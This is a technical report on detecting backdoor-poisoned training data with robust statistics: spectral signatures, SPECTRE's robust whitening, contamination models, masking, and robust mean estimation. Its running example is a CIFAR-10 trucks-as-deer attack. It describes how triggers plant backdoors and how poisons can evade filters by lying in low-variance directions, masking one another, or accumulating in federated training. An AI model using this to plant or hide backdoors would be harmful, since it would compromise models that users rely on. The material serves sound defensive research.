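# Robust mean and covariance estimation for filtering poisoned training data

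## What a poison filter is given and what it must do

Robust mean and covariance estimation is a branch of statistics concerned with estimating the centre and spread of a data set when someone may have tampered with a few of the points. Work on it goes back to the 1960s. More recently, researchers in machine-learning security have used its methods to find poisoned examples in the training data of neural networks. An attacker plants these examples so that the trained network misbehaves when given a signal the attacker chose. A poison filter is a program that tries to find and delete these examples.

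Attackers can tamper with training data because much of it comes from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes outsiders who put corrupted files on the web for a harvesting program to collect, and others who send bad samples straight to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter. Some attackers only want to make the model worse. This report is concerned with those who use poisoned data to plant a backdoor, which makes the model output a label the attacker chose whenever an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model responds normally to inputs without the trigger, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor.

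A poison filter defends a model by cleaning its training data. *GradSentry* (2026), which filters the data used to fine-tune language models, distinguishes methods that clean data before or during training from methods that repair a model after training and methods that look for triggers in the inputs of a running model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, counts data cleaning among the dominant defences applied before training.

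### Trucks labelled "deer"

This report uses one example throughout, an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes with 5,000 training images each. The attacker takes between 125 and 500 pictures of trucks, sets one pixel in each to a fixed colour (the trigger), labels them "deer" and adds them to the training set. "Deer" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants images with the trigger to receive. The example comes from *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the main defence built on robust covariance estimation.

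The attack works because the odd pixel is the only feature in the truck picture that goes with the label "deer", so training ties the label to the pixel. A person who saw the picture and label side by side would notice the wrong label at once, so the attacker counts on nobody looking.

Hayase and colleagues measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class, on networks trained with no defence at all:

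| Poisoned trucks | Relative to the 5,000 clean deer | Share of all images labelled "deer" | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 9.1% | 94.2% |
| 250 | 5% | 4.8% | 89.0% |
| 125 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 62.7% |

Hayase and colleagues took their threat model, which sets out what the attacker knows and may do, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018). The attacker has the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm, but only the user trains the network, on whatever data arrive. The attacker chooses a trigger, a target label and the number of poisons. The attack must make the network assign triggered images to the target class without reducing its accuracy on clean images, which would make the user suspicious.

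The user has the whole suspect dataset but, in the setting of Hayase and colleagues, no trusted clean images to compare it with. This rules out many ordinary outlier detectors, which learn what normal data look like from a clean sample.

### Train, extract, filter, retrain

The defence has four steps. First, the user trains a network on all 50,500 images, including the 500 poisoned trucks. The resulting network has a working backdoor, but it is used only to turn images into numbers and is never deployed.

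Next the user runs every training image through the network and records the activations of one layer. These d numbers are the image's representation, or feature vector. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, d is 4,096. The user then groups the vectors by label. The "deer" group has 5,500 vectors, and the user doesn't know which come from images of deer and which from images of trucks.

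The third step is the filter itself, which gives every vector in the pile an outlier score and deletes the images with the highest scores. Both Tran and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues delete 1.5 times the expected number of poisons, which is 750 images here. Finally, the user discards the first network and trains a new one, from fresh random weights, on the remaining 49,750 images.

The trigger is present in the pixels, but when Tran and colleagues tried their filter on the raw images, the signal was too weak to detect. They suggest that a network's features make it easier to detect because a trigger nearly determines the label. Training therefore makes the network respond strongly to the trigger, which moves the triggered trucks away from the real deer in feature space. Experiments support this intuition, and a later section discusses whether it must hold for every backdoor that works.

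### Mean, covariance and whitening

The filter has to decide which of 5,500 vectors are far from the rest, and "far" needs a definition. Two summaries of the data supply it. The mean μ is the average vector. The covariance matrix Σ is the average of the products of deviations from the mean:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}.$$

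Σ is a d × d matrix that gives the variance of the data in every direction. The variance along a unit vector v is $v^{\top}\Sigma v$. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix only scales, so $\Sigma v = \lambda v$, and λ is the variance along it. The principal components are these eigenvectors, sorted from largest variance to smallest.

Suppose each image has only two features, so the images can be plotted on a plane, and the clean deer form a long, thin ellipse tilted along the rising diagonal. Their standard deviation is 10 along the diagonal and 2 across it. The top principal component is the long axis, with variance 100, and the second is the short axis, with variance 4. Now put the centre of the poisoned trucks 8 units from the centre of the deer, along the short axis. The trucks are visibly outside the ellipse, but they don't stand out on either feature alone or by plain distance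 from the centre. On each feature they are off by about 5.7, while the deer have a standard deviation of 7.2. If the deer follow a normal distribution, more than two in five of them lie further than 8 units from their centre.

Whitening turns that impression into arithmetic. It subtracts the mean and divides each principal direction by its own standard deviation, which in symbols is

$$x \mapsto \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu).$$

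The ellipse becomes a round cloud with variance 1 in every direction. The trucks' centre was 8 units out along an axis with standard deviation 2, so it now lies 4 units from the middle, and of 5,000 normally distributed deer fewer than two would be expected that far out. Distance measured after whitening is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}.$$

It measures distance in standard deviations of the clean data. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes a detector that scores each representation this way, with μ and Σ computed from clean validation images. The user in the running case has no such images and must estimate the μ and Σ of the deer from a set to which the attacker has added trucks, which distort both estimates. Robust estimation is meant to limit that distortion.

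From here on, n is the number of examples carrying the target label, clean and poisoned together, which is 5,500 in the largest attack. Each feature vector has d entries. Because 5,500 vectors are far too few to estimate a covariance matrix with 4,096 rows and columns accurately, filters first project the data onto a smaller number of dimensions, k. The difference between the poisoned mean and the clean mean is Δ, and ρ is the length of Δ after whitening with the clean covariance Σ, $\rho = \|\Sigma^{-1/2}\Delta\|$. In the picture above, Δ has length 8 and ρ is 4.

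The poison rate ε is the share of those n examples that are poisoned. SPECTRE instead divides the number of poisons by the number of clean examples, so its ratio r corresponds to ε = r/(1+r), and its "ε = 10%" is a share of 9.1%. It also uses n in two ways, for all the vectors in the pile in its pseudocode and for the clean ones alone in its rule for how many to remove. The discrepancy is small at these rates, but it changes how many images a filter deletes. Other papers write α or η for the poison rate.

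### How much power to grant the attacker

Proving that an estimator survives tampering requires defining what tampering is allowed. In the older definition, Huber contamination, named after the statistician Peter Huber, each example is drawn with probability 1−ε from the clean distribution D and with probability ε from another distribution N that the adversary chooses. The data then follow the mixture (1−ε)D + εN. In strong contamination, as Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) define it in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, the adversary inspects all n clean samples, then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, identifies two advantages this gives the adversary over Huber contamination. The adversary sees the sample before acting and can remove points as well as add them.

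The truck attacker has the first advantage, because the threat model lets it see the training data, but not the second, because it deletes no deer. Huber's blind adversary is therefore too weak a description. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021) study this intermediate case in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*. Their adversary looks at the clean sample and then adds points to it, which they remark security researchers commonly call "data poisoning". It adds ε/(1−ε) points for every clean one, so with ε = 1/11 and 5,000 deer, it adds the 500 trucks.

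Strong contamination is the safer of the two standard definitions to assume. It covers the add-only attacker, because a strong adversary can get the same result by discarding a random εn of the clean points and adding εn poisons. A proof that an estimator works under strong contamination therefore applies here too, but a proof under Huber contamination does not fully cover this attacker.

In principle, an adversary that sees the dataset is not much stronger than one that doesn't. Blanc and colleagues proved that for added points the two are equivalent up to a polynomial factor in the number of samples, and Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended this to every kind of corruption they considered. Their method is to collect a larger sample, let the adversary corrupt it, and run the original algorithm on a random subsample. Blanc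 and Valiant conclude that hiding a dataset from an attacker adds little robustness.

A polynomial increase in sample size can still be too large for a class of 5,000 images. The general bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, and some increase is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) shows that when testing the mean of a Gaussian, a sighted add-only adversary can raise the requirement from n samples to roughly n^(4/3). Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a test that needed 5,000 images would then need about 85,000. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) shows that some families of distributions are learnable against the blind add-only adversary but not against the sighted one.

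Both definitions also differ from the running case in how the adversary acts. They assume that it can place its points anywhere and that the remaining clean points don't change. In the running case, the attacker edits images, and a network trained on the poisoned data turns them into vectors. The attacker therefore controls the poisoned vectors only indirectly, and also shifts the vectors of the real deer. When a theorem assumes that the clean features are Gaussian, it means the features that the backdoored network computes from clean images.

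### Three goals that are easy to confuse

A user might want a filter to estimate the clean mean accurately, to delete every poisoned example, or to ensure that the retrained model has no backdoor. A filter that achieves one of these goals may still fail at the others.

Robust statistics was developed to produce accurate estimates from contaminated data. In Kamath's summary, an estimator must meet an error bound that depends on the corruption rate. It does not have to identify the corrupted points, and Diakonikolas and Kane write that it is "not necessary to detect and remove all outliers", only those that noticeably move the estimate. A poison that hardly moves the mean can stay in the data without violating the error bound.

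The user of a filter cares about the model trained on the filtered data, and the number of poisoned examples that survive can be a misleading measure of how well that model resists the attack. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, the filter left 57 of 250 poisoned images in the training set, yet the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The rate for a network trained without poison was 1.2%. That is the proper baseline, since even a clean network puts some triggered images in the target class by mistake. For one trigger aimed at "cat", it did so 8.0% of the time. Hayase and colleagues report a case in which 14 of 500 poisoned examples survived and the attack success rate was zero.

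The likely reason is that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples to work. With no defence at all, 31 truck images carrying the single-pixel trigger gave an attack success rate of only 7.5%, and 15 gave a rate of practically zero. A filter can therefore miss a few poisoned examples and still stop the attack, as long as fewer than the minimum remain. But the minimum depends on the attack, and the user does not know it. When Hayase and colleagues tested poisons made from slightly distorted pictures of real deer, 62 of them were enough for an attack success rate of 85.6%.

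Deleting too many images also loses clean data. If the filter removes 750 images and only 500 are poisoned, at least 250 of those removed are clean images of deer. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the retrained networks kept a clean accuracy between 92.5% and 93.5%. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that performance must hold up even when the original data contains no poison.

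Poisoned contributions that get past a filter matter more when training never stops. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, studied networks that many parties train together over repeated rounds, each on its own data. With 3% of the participants malicious, they ran a range of defences, including two adaptations of SPECTRE, for 12,000 rounds on a set of handwritten characters. Each defence caught most of the bad contributions in any given round, but the few that slipped through added up, and the attack success rate eventually approached 100% under every existing defence they compared.

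## Which distance separates poisoned from clean examples

The poisoned trucks distort both the mean and the covariance of the group labelled "deer". Whether they stand out depends on the size of that distortion, which a short calculation gives exactly.

### What the poisons add to the covariance

Let the clean vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ_clean. Let the poisoned vectors, a share ε of the group, have mean μ + Δ and covariance Σ_poison. The mean of the whole group is then μ + εΔ, so the clean centre lies ε‖Δ‖ from it on one side and the poisoned centre lies (1−ε)‖Δ‖ from it on the other. These offsets add ε²ΔΔᵀ to the clean vectors' average product of deviations and (1−ε)²ΔΔᵀ to the poisoned vectors'. Weighting the two parts by their shares gives the covariance of the group:

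$$\Sigma_{\text{group}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The factor in the last term comes from (1−ε)ε² + ε(1−ε)² = ε(1−ε).

The last term is the spectral signature of the poisons. It adds a variance of ε(1−ε)(vᵀΔ)² along a unit vector v. This reaches its maximum of ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² when v is parallel to Δ and is zero when v is perpendicular to Δ. The added variance depends on the number of poisons as well as their distance. With 500 trucks among 5,000 deer, ε(1−ε) is 0.083, but with 125 trucks it is 0.024, so the same separation adds less than a third as much variance.

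Tran and colleagues introduced the simplest spectral filter. It scores each example as ((x − μ_group)ᵀv)², where v is the top principal component of the group, and deletes the examples with the highest scores. Newer defences still use this kind of projection. For example, *SCRUB-FL* (2026) flags examples whose projection on the top direction is well above the mean. The method works if v lies close to Δ, which requires the last term of the covariance to outweigh the natural variation of the deer.

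Suppose that the poisons have the same covariance as the clean examples, and that Δ lies along a principal axis of the clean data. Write λ_Δ for the clean variance on that axis and λ₁ for the largest clean variance on any axis. Then Δ becomes the top principal component exactly when

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\|\Delta\|^2 > \lambda_1 - \lambda_\Delta .$$

If the clean data vary equally in all directions, the right-hand side is zero and any separation is enough, given unlimited data. If Δ lies along a direction in which the clean data vary much less than in others, the separation has to be large enough to make up the whole difference in variance.

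In a case with two features, the clean examples have variance 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The poisons have the same covariance, their centre is at Δ = (0, 6), and ε is 0.05. The group's variance is still 100 on the first axis, but on the second it rises from 1 to 1 + 0.0475 × 36 = 2.71. The top principal component is therefore the first axis, where the poisons and the clean examples have the same mean and variance. If the group has 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and the filter deletes the 375 with the highest scores, it deletes about 7.5% of each kind, removing about 19 poisons and leaving 231. The second axis would become the top component only if ‖Δ‖² exceeded 99/0.0475, or about 2,084, which means a separation of about 46 instead of 6.

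### The condition of Tran, Li and Mądry

Tran and colleagues gave a general condition under which their filter succeeds. They call a clean distribution D and a poisoned distribution W ε-spectrally separable if some cutoff t > 0 satisfies

$$\Pr_{X\sim D}\big[\,|(X-\mu_{\text{group}})^{\top}v| > t\,\big] < \varepsilon, \qquad \Pr_{X\sim W}\big[\,|(X-\mu_{\text{group}})^{\top}v| < t\,\big] < \varepsilon,$$

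where v is again the top principal component of the mixture. In words, fewer than a share ε of the clean examples project beyond the cutoff, and fewer than a share ε of the poisons fall short of it. Their lemma assumes that neither distribution has variance above σ² in any direction. The two are then spectrally separable if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality. For any distribution with finite variance σ², at most a fraction σ²/s² of the probability lies further than s from the mean. Setting s = σ/√ε makes this bound equal to ε.

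First one shows that v must point partly along Δ. Since v is the direction of largest variance, the variance along it is at least the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖². By the covariance formula, the variance along v is also at most σ² + ε(1−ε)(vᵀΔ)². Putting the two together gives

$$(v^{\top}\Delta)^2 \ge \|\Delta\|^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

When ε = 0.05 and the separation just meets the condition, (vᵀΔ)² is at least 4.95σ²/ε, so the two centres are at least 2.22σ/√ε apart along v.

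With the cutoff at t = ε|vᵀΔ| + σ/√ε, a clean example beyond it is more than σ/√ε from the clean centre, and Chebyshev's inequality limits such examples to a share ε. A poisoned example inside the cutoff must be at least (1−2ε)|vᵀΔ| − σ/√ε from the poisoned centre. At ε = 0.05 that distance is slightly more than σ/√ε, so the share of such examples is also below ε. The printed proof leaves out the factor 1−2ε. With the factor restored, the constant 6 is only just large enough at ε = 0.05, and at ε = 0.1 the same argument needs about 7.4. This matters little, since Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary.

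In the two-feature case, σ² has to be 100 because it must bound the variance in the widest direction, even though the poisons are separated along a different one. The lemma then requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 12,000, but it is only 36.

The lemma applies to infinite data. For a finite sample, Tran and colleagues raise the constant to 10 and require on the order of d log n/ε examples. With d = 4,096 features and ε = 0.05, d/ε alone is about 82,000, far more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class.

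### What they measured on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues also report the top three singular values of the centred matrix of representations for two attacks, one that labelled marked planes as birds and another that labelled marked cars as cats. The variance along each principal component is the square of the corresponding singular value divided by the number of examples.

| Examples in the class | Largest | Second | Third |
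|---|---|---|---|
| Birds alone | 1,194 | 1,116 | 968 |
| Birds and poisoned planes | 1,613 | 1,207 | 1,130 |
| Cats alone | 1,017 | 892 | 878 |
| Cats and poisoned cars | 1,884 | 1,031 | 914 |

In both attacks, adding poisons sharply increases the largest value, and the second-largest value is then close to what the largest was without them. This is expected when the poisons add one new direction with a larger value than the existing ones.

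The reported shifts of the mean let us check the covariance formula. Adding the poisons moved the mean by 6.19 for the birds and 7.34 for the cats, and under the formula this shift equals ε‖Δ‖. With 500 poisons per class, the rate that these two triggers needed to work, ε is 1/11, so ‖Δ‖ is about 68 for the birds and 81 for the cats. The separation then adds a variance of about 384 for the birds, compared with a largest clean variance of 285, and about 539 for the cats, compared with 207. Because the added variance exceeds the largest clean variance in both classes, the top component turns towards Δ.

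Neither attack meets the lemma's condition, though. For the birds, ‖Δ‖² is about 4,600 and the lemma requires about 18,800. For the cats, the figures are 6,500 and 13,600. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, so a filter can still work when it isn't met.

Cruder scores did worse in the same experiments. The lengths of the poisoned and clean representations overlapped substantially, and projecting on a random direction didn't separate them either. Tran and colleagues then made the clean class more varied by merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets", which they poisoned with marked cars. The filter removed every poisoned example in all eight runs with this class. The merged class had more variance of its own, but evidently no more than these triggers added.

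### Measuring the separation in clean standard deviations

In the two-feature case, the two groups are easy to separate if you measure along the second axis, where the poisons are centred six standard deviations from the clean examples. The filter needs a way to rank directions by how well they separate the two groups, instead of by how much the data vary.

Along any direction u, the distance between the two centres is |uᵀΔ| and the clean standard deviation is √(uᵀΣ_clean u). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds their ratio:

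$$\frac{|u^{\top}\Delta|}{\sqrt{u^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{clean}}\,u}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\Delta^{\top}\Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1}\Delta} \;=\; \rho,$$

with equality when u is proportional to Σ_clean⁻¹Δ. So ρ, the length of Δ after whitening with the clean covariance, is the largest number of clean standard deviations by which any single direction can separate the centres. It is the distance that matters to a filter, and the plain length ‖Δ‖ can be a poor guide to it.

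The direction that best separates two groups often differs from the line joining their centres, as Brubaker and Vempala (2008) point out in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, a paper on sorting unlabelled points into the groups they came from. If the poisons in the two-feature case move to Δ = (6, 6), the centres are 8.5 units apart. The clean standard deviation along the line between them is 7.1, so the separation in that direction is 1.2 standard deviations, while along the second axis it is still 6 standard deviations.

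Whitening with the clean covariance turns the best direction into the direction of greatest variance. If the poisons share the clean covariance, the group's covariance becomes

$$I + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\tilde\Delta\tilde\Delta^{\top}, \qquad \tilde\Delta = \Sigma_{\text{clean}}^{-1/2}\Delta,$$

where I is the identity matrix, with variance 1 in every direction. The variance is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ² along the whitened separation and 1 everywhere else. In the original two-feature case that is 2.71 on the second axis and 1 on the first, so the top principal component is now the second axis. If both groups are Gaussian, deleting the 375 highest scores removes practically all 250 poisons and about 125 clean examples.

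The condition in the lemma of Tran and colleagues still isn't satisfied after whitening. With σ² = 1 it requires ρ² ≥ 120, and ρ² is only 36. The requirement is this strict because the lemma uses Chebyshev's inequality, which allows 5% of the examples to lie more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, while a Gaussian has about eight in a million that far out. A later section gives a much weaker requirement for Gaussian features.

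### Why the ordinary covariance will not do

All of this assumes that the user knows Σ_clean. The covariance of the whole group, poisons included, does not work as a substitute, because whitening a data set with its own covariance always produces data whose covariance is the identity matrix. Every direction then has variance 1, including the direction of the poisons, so the top principal component is arbitrary.

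The distances shrink too. In clean standard deviations, the poisons are ρ from the clean centre, and the group's variance in that direction is 1 + ε(1−ε)ρ². Whitening with the group's covariance divides by that variance, so the squared distance between the centres becomes

$$\frac{\rho^2}{1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\rho^2} \;<\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

At ε = 0.05, the squared distance can't exceed 21, which limits the distance to about 4.6. Poisons 6 standard deviations out have a measured distance of 3.6, those 20 out have 4.5, and those 100 out have only 4.6. Poisons further away increase the estimated covariance used to measure distance, an effect statisticians call masking. More poisons also mask one another better. With 500 trucks among 5,000 deer, the squared distance can't exceed 12.1, or about 3.5 standard deviations.

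The bound holds for any covariance of the poisoned examples. The group's covariance is a sum of terms, including ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ, and each term is nonnegative in every direction. After whitening, the sum is 1 in every direction, so this term is at most 1, and dividing by ε(1−ε) gives the bound.

Ordinary whitening is reversible, so it doesn't destroy the information. Brubaker and Vempala show that the groups can stay separated in a way that principal components don't reveal. In the two-feature case, the whitened clean examples have a variance of 1/2.71, or 0.37, along the separating axis and 1 along the other. The two groups form thin, parallel slabs, like pancakes. The gap between them supplies the rest of the variance along the separating axis, so the total is 1 in both directions.

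Brubaker and Vempala's method gives each whitened point a weight that falls with its distance from the centre, then recomputes the mean and covariance. If the groups differ in size, the reweighted mean can shift along the line joining their centres, which gives the direction that separates them. If the shift is too small, the method uses the top principal component of the reweighted points instead. Brubaker and Vempala prove that this works for two Gaussian groups if their separation is at least proportional to 1/w², where w is the share of the smaller group. At w = 0.05, 1/w² is 400, and the required separation is 400 multiplied by a constant, a logarithmic term and the standard deviations. The method may also work at smaller separations, but the proof doesn't guarantee it for a few hundred poisoned examples at six standard deviations.

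Wang and colleagues constructed a case in which the plain filter and ordinary whitening both fail even though the separation ρ can be arbitrarily large. The clean vectors have mean zero and variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where their variance is only δσ². All the poisons are at the point au, so ρ = a/(σ√δ), which grows without bound as δ shrinks.

Without whitening, an attacker in this construction only needs to satisfy εa² < (1−δ)σ². The variance along u then stays below the variance in every other direction, so the top principal component is perpendicular to u. Every poison projects onto the centre of the clean data and gets the lowest possible score, so the filter deletes only clean examples. If ε = 0.05, deleting 7.5% of the group raises the share of poisons from 5% to 5.4%.

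With ordinary whitening, the filter does no better than chance at finding u. In d dimensions, a random unit vector typically overlaps any given direction by about 1/√d. For d = 4,096 that overlap is 1/64, which reduces a separation of at most 4.6 to less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Scoring by distance from the centre also fails, because the clean examples have an average squared distance of about d and the poisons have 19 or less. The poisons therefore look like the most typical members of the class.

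This example is a constructed worst case, and real poisons don't all share one feature vector. But ordinary whitening also removed fewer poisons than robust whitening in most of the attacks that Hayase and colleagues used to compare the two, which are described in a later section.

### Where the signatures of real attacks lie

Hayase and colleagues found that the signature of poisoned examples commonly lies in directions where the clean features vary little, and that the plain filter failed for this reason under most of the attacks they tried. The plain filter would be enough if the poisoned examples always lay along the direction in which the clean features vary most.

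Hayase and colleagues' clearest illustration is a three-way pixel attack, in which the attacker divides the poisons into three groups, marks each group with a different pixel, and uses all three pixels together at test time. If the groups' representations shift by the same distance in perpendicular directions, each direction gets only a third of the extra variance that a single-pixel attack would add to one. The researchers plotted 5,000 clean deer and 125 poisoned trucks under this attack. In histograms of the representations' lengths and of their projections on the top principal component, the poisons were mixed in with the deer. After the researchers whitened the representations with a robust estimate of the clean covariance, the projections on the new top component separated the poisons from the deer, with values up to about 15. When they repeated the procedure on the raw pixels, the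 projections reached only about 4.

A second pair of plots shows a two-way attack with 250 poisons. The poisons are indistinguishable from the clean examples when projected onto the top two principal components. They are visibly separate on the two-dimensional plane that best separates the two groups, where the representations have less variance. Hayase and colleagues had to know which examples were poisoned to choose that plane, so a user couldn't have drawn the second plot, but it shows that the separation was already present in the features.

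Adding more poisoned examples doesn't necessarily make them separable from clean ones without whitening. In a three-way attack with 500 poisoned examples, none of the top eight principal components separated the two groups before whitening. After whitening with the true clean covariance, the top component did, and it still did when Hayase and colleagues used a robust estimate instead.

Work on other kinds of data also suggests that the top direction is often the wrong one. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) studied spectral filters on models that process code. It cites earlier work in which scores built from ten or more directions beat the single top direction. In its own tests, other settings beat the usual ones in two thirds of the attack scenarios. For one trigger at a 5% poison rate, the attack success rate after filtering was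 100% with the usual settings and 4.29% with the best ones. The tests varied the encoder and the share of data removed as well as the number of directions, so the improvement can't be credited to the directions alone.

A theoretical result offers one possible reason why poisons would end up in narrow directions. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a small model in which one unit with a quadratic response learns to tell apart two Gaussian classes, after an attacker has shifted some examples of one class by a trigger and relabelled them. Attack success depends on the trigger only through its size and angles after whitening. For a trigger in direction v, the strength the attacker needs is proportional to 1/√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), so the attacker needs the least strength in the direction where the clean data vary least. (The paper's commentary states the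 reverse, but the formula contains the inverse of Σ.) The model covers only raw inputs and a single unit, so the result is only a hint about the features of a deep network.

### When whitening cannot help

Whitening only rescales existing separation. Suppose ρ is 1 and ε is 0.05. Even with the exact clean covariance, the variance along the separation is only 1.05. Estimating a single variance from 5,000 Gaussian examples gives a standard error of about 2%, so among dozens of directions, some will exceed 1.05 by chance. Knowing the right direction wouldn't help much either. Deleting the furthest 7.5% of the examples on the poisons' side would catch about 30% of the poisons.

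If the poisons have the same mean as the clean examples, Δ is zero, and so is the last term of the covariance formula. Their spread may still reveal them. If the poisons have a whitened variance of 10 in some direction where the clean examples have 1, the group's variance there is 0.95 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45. If the poisons also have the same covariance as the clean examples, Σ_group equals Σ_clean whatever the poison rate, and no filter that relies on means and covariances can find them.

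The spread of the poisons can also interfere with detection when the separation is large. In a single-pixel attack with 500 poisons, Hayase and colleagues found that the poisoned representations varied strongly in many directions, so the term εΣ_poison pulled the top component away from Δ. Even after robust whitening, the top component was 35.7 degrees from Δ and didn't separate the poisons from the deer on its own. A score that uses several directions is the remedy in this case.

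Some attacks seem to leave too little separation at the layer the user has chosen. When Hayase and colleagues marked 125 dog images with a three-way trigger and labelled them "cat", SPECTRE removed only one of them, and the retrained network still classified 66.8% of triggered images as cats. The two filters they compared it with also failed, removing six and two poisoned images and leaving attack success rates of 51.6% and 65.5% after retraining. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean representations before the layer they took features from, though they didn't test this.

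## Estimating the mean of the clean examples

Whitening requires estimates of the clean mean and covariance. The mean is easier to estimate, and the same method can also be used for the covariance, which is a mean of products of features.

### Why simple remedies fail in high dimension

Suppose the clean examples are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance I, so distances are measured in standard deviations of the clean data. With d features, the squared distance of a clean example from μ averages d and is usually close to it. When d = 4,096, the typical distance is 64, and nearly all clean examples are between 62 and 66 from μ.

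Suppose an attacker places a share ε = 0.05 of the group at the point μ + (1, 1, …, 1). Each poisoned example is 64 from μ, like a typical clean example, and each of its features is off by only one standard deviation. But together the poisoned examples shift the group's mean by 0.05 in every coordinate, a distance of 0.05 × 64 = 3.2. In general, the shift is ε√d.

Deleting the examples furthest from the centre doesn't help. The University of Washington's *Lecture 3* (2025) explains that the cutoff must be at least about √d to keep the clean examples, and that poisons can sit just inside it. The lecture is from Jerry Li's course *Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (2025), and several of the proofs below come from its notes.

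Taking the median of each coordinate separately doesn't help either. With 5% of the values at 1 and the rest Gaussian around 0, the median moves to the point x where 0.95Φ(x) = 0.5 (Φ(x) is the share of a standard Gaussian below x). That gives x = 0.066, and over 4,096 coordinates the error is 4.2, slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019) discuss other candidates in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*. The geometric median, which minimises the sum of distances to the data, can also have an error of order ε√d. Maximum likelihood for a Gaussian of known covariance returns the ordinary mean.

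Statisticians have long known an estimator without this flaw, John Tukey's generalisation of the median to many dimensions. The depth of a point is the smallest share of the data on either side of any plane through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. For Gaussian data with ε below 1/6, its error with unlimited samples is at most Φ⁻¹(½ + 3ε), which is 0.39 at ε = 0.05 in any dimension. But computing it is NP-hard, and the known methods take time exponential in d. In 1997 Huber complained that the robust methods available then couldn't even handle a regression with a 2,000 by 50 matrix.

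Efficient estimators whose error barely depends on the dimension, or doesn't depend on it at all, first appeared in 2016, in the initial version of the paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues and in *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016).

### A small group can shift the mean only by adding variance

Both papers exploit a fact that follows from the covariance formula of the previous section. Poisons whose mean differs from the clean mean by Δ move the group's mean by s = εΔ and add ε(1−ε)ΔΔᵀ to its covariance. Substituting Δ = s/ε, the variance they add along the direction of s is

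$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\|s\|^2 .$$

The top eigenvalue λ of the group's covariance is its largest variance in any direction, so it can't be smaller than this. Therefore

$$\|s\| \le \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\lambda}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

At ε = 0.05, a shift in the mean adds 19 times its square to the variance. The cluster that moved the mean by 3.2 raises the variance in its direction from 1 to about 195, although each of its members looks ordinary. The user can compute λ without knowing which examples are poisoned. If λ is small, the mean is nearly right. If λ is large, its eigenvector gives a direction to search for outliers.

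A strong adversary can also delete clean examples, and a filter may delete a few more. *Lecture 4* (2025) of Li's course covers this. Suppose the clean sample, before any tampering, has mean μ_clean and variance at most C in every direction. Then for any weighting w that takes away at most a share ε of the total weight, the weighted mean μ(w) satisfies

$$\|\mu(w)-\mu_{\text{clean}}\| \le \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}\left(\sqrt{2C\varepsilon}+\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}\right),$$

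where λ is now the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance.

The proof projects everything onto the direction of the shift and splits the shift into contributions from the planted points and the missing clean weight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds each contribution by the square root of the product of its weight and a variance. The planted points have weight at most ε and variance at most λ, which gives √(ελ). The adversary and the weighting each remove at most ε of the clean weight, so the missing weight is at most 2ε. Its variance is at most C, which gives √(2Cε). The factor 1/(1−ε) appears because the covariance measures deviations from the shifted mean instead of the clean one.

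The term √(2Cε) reflects a property called resilience. A data set is (σ, ε)-resilient if every subset that keeps at least a 1−ε share of the points has a mean within σ of the original mean. With unlimited computing time, resilience alone is enough to recover the mean, by searching for any resilient subset of the right size. That subset shares most of its points with the clean data, so the two means must be close. The eigenvalue's advantage over resilience is that a computer can check it quickly.

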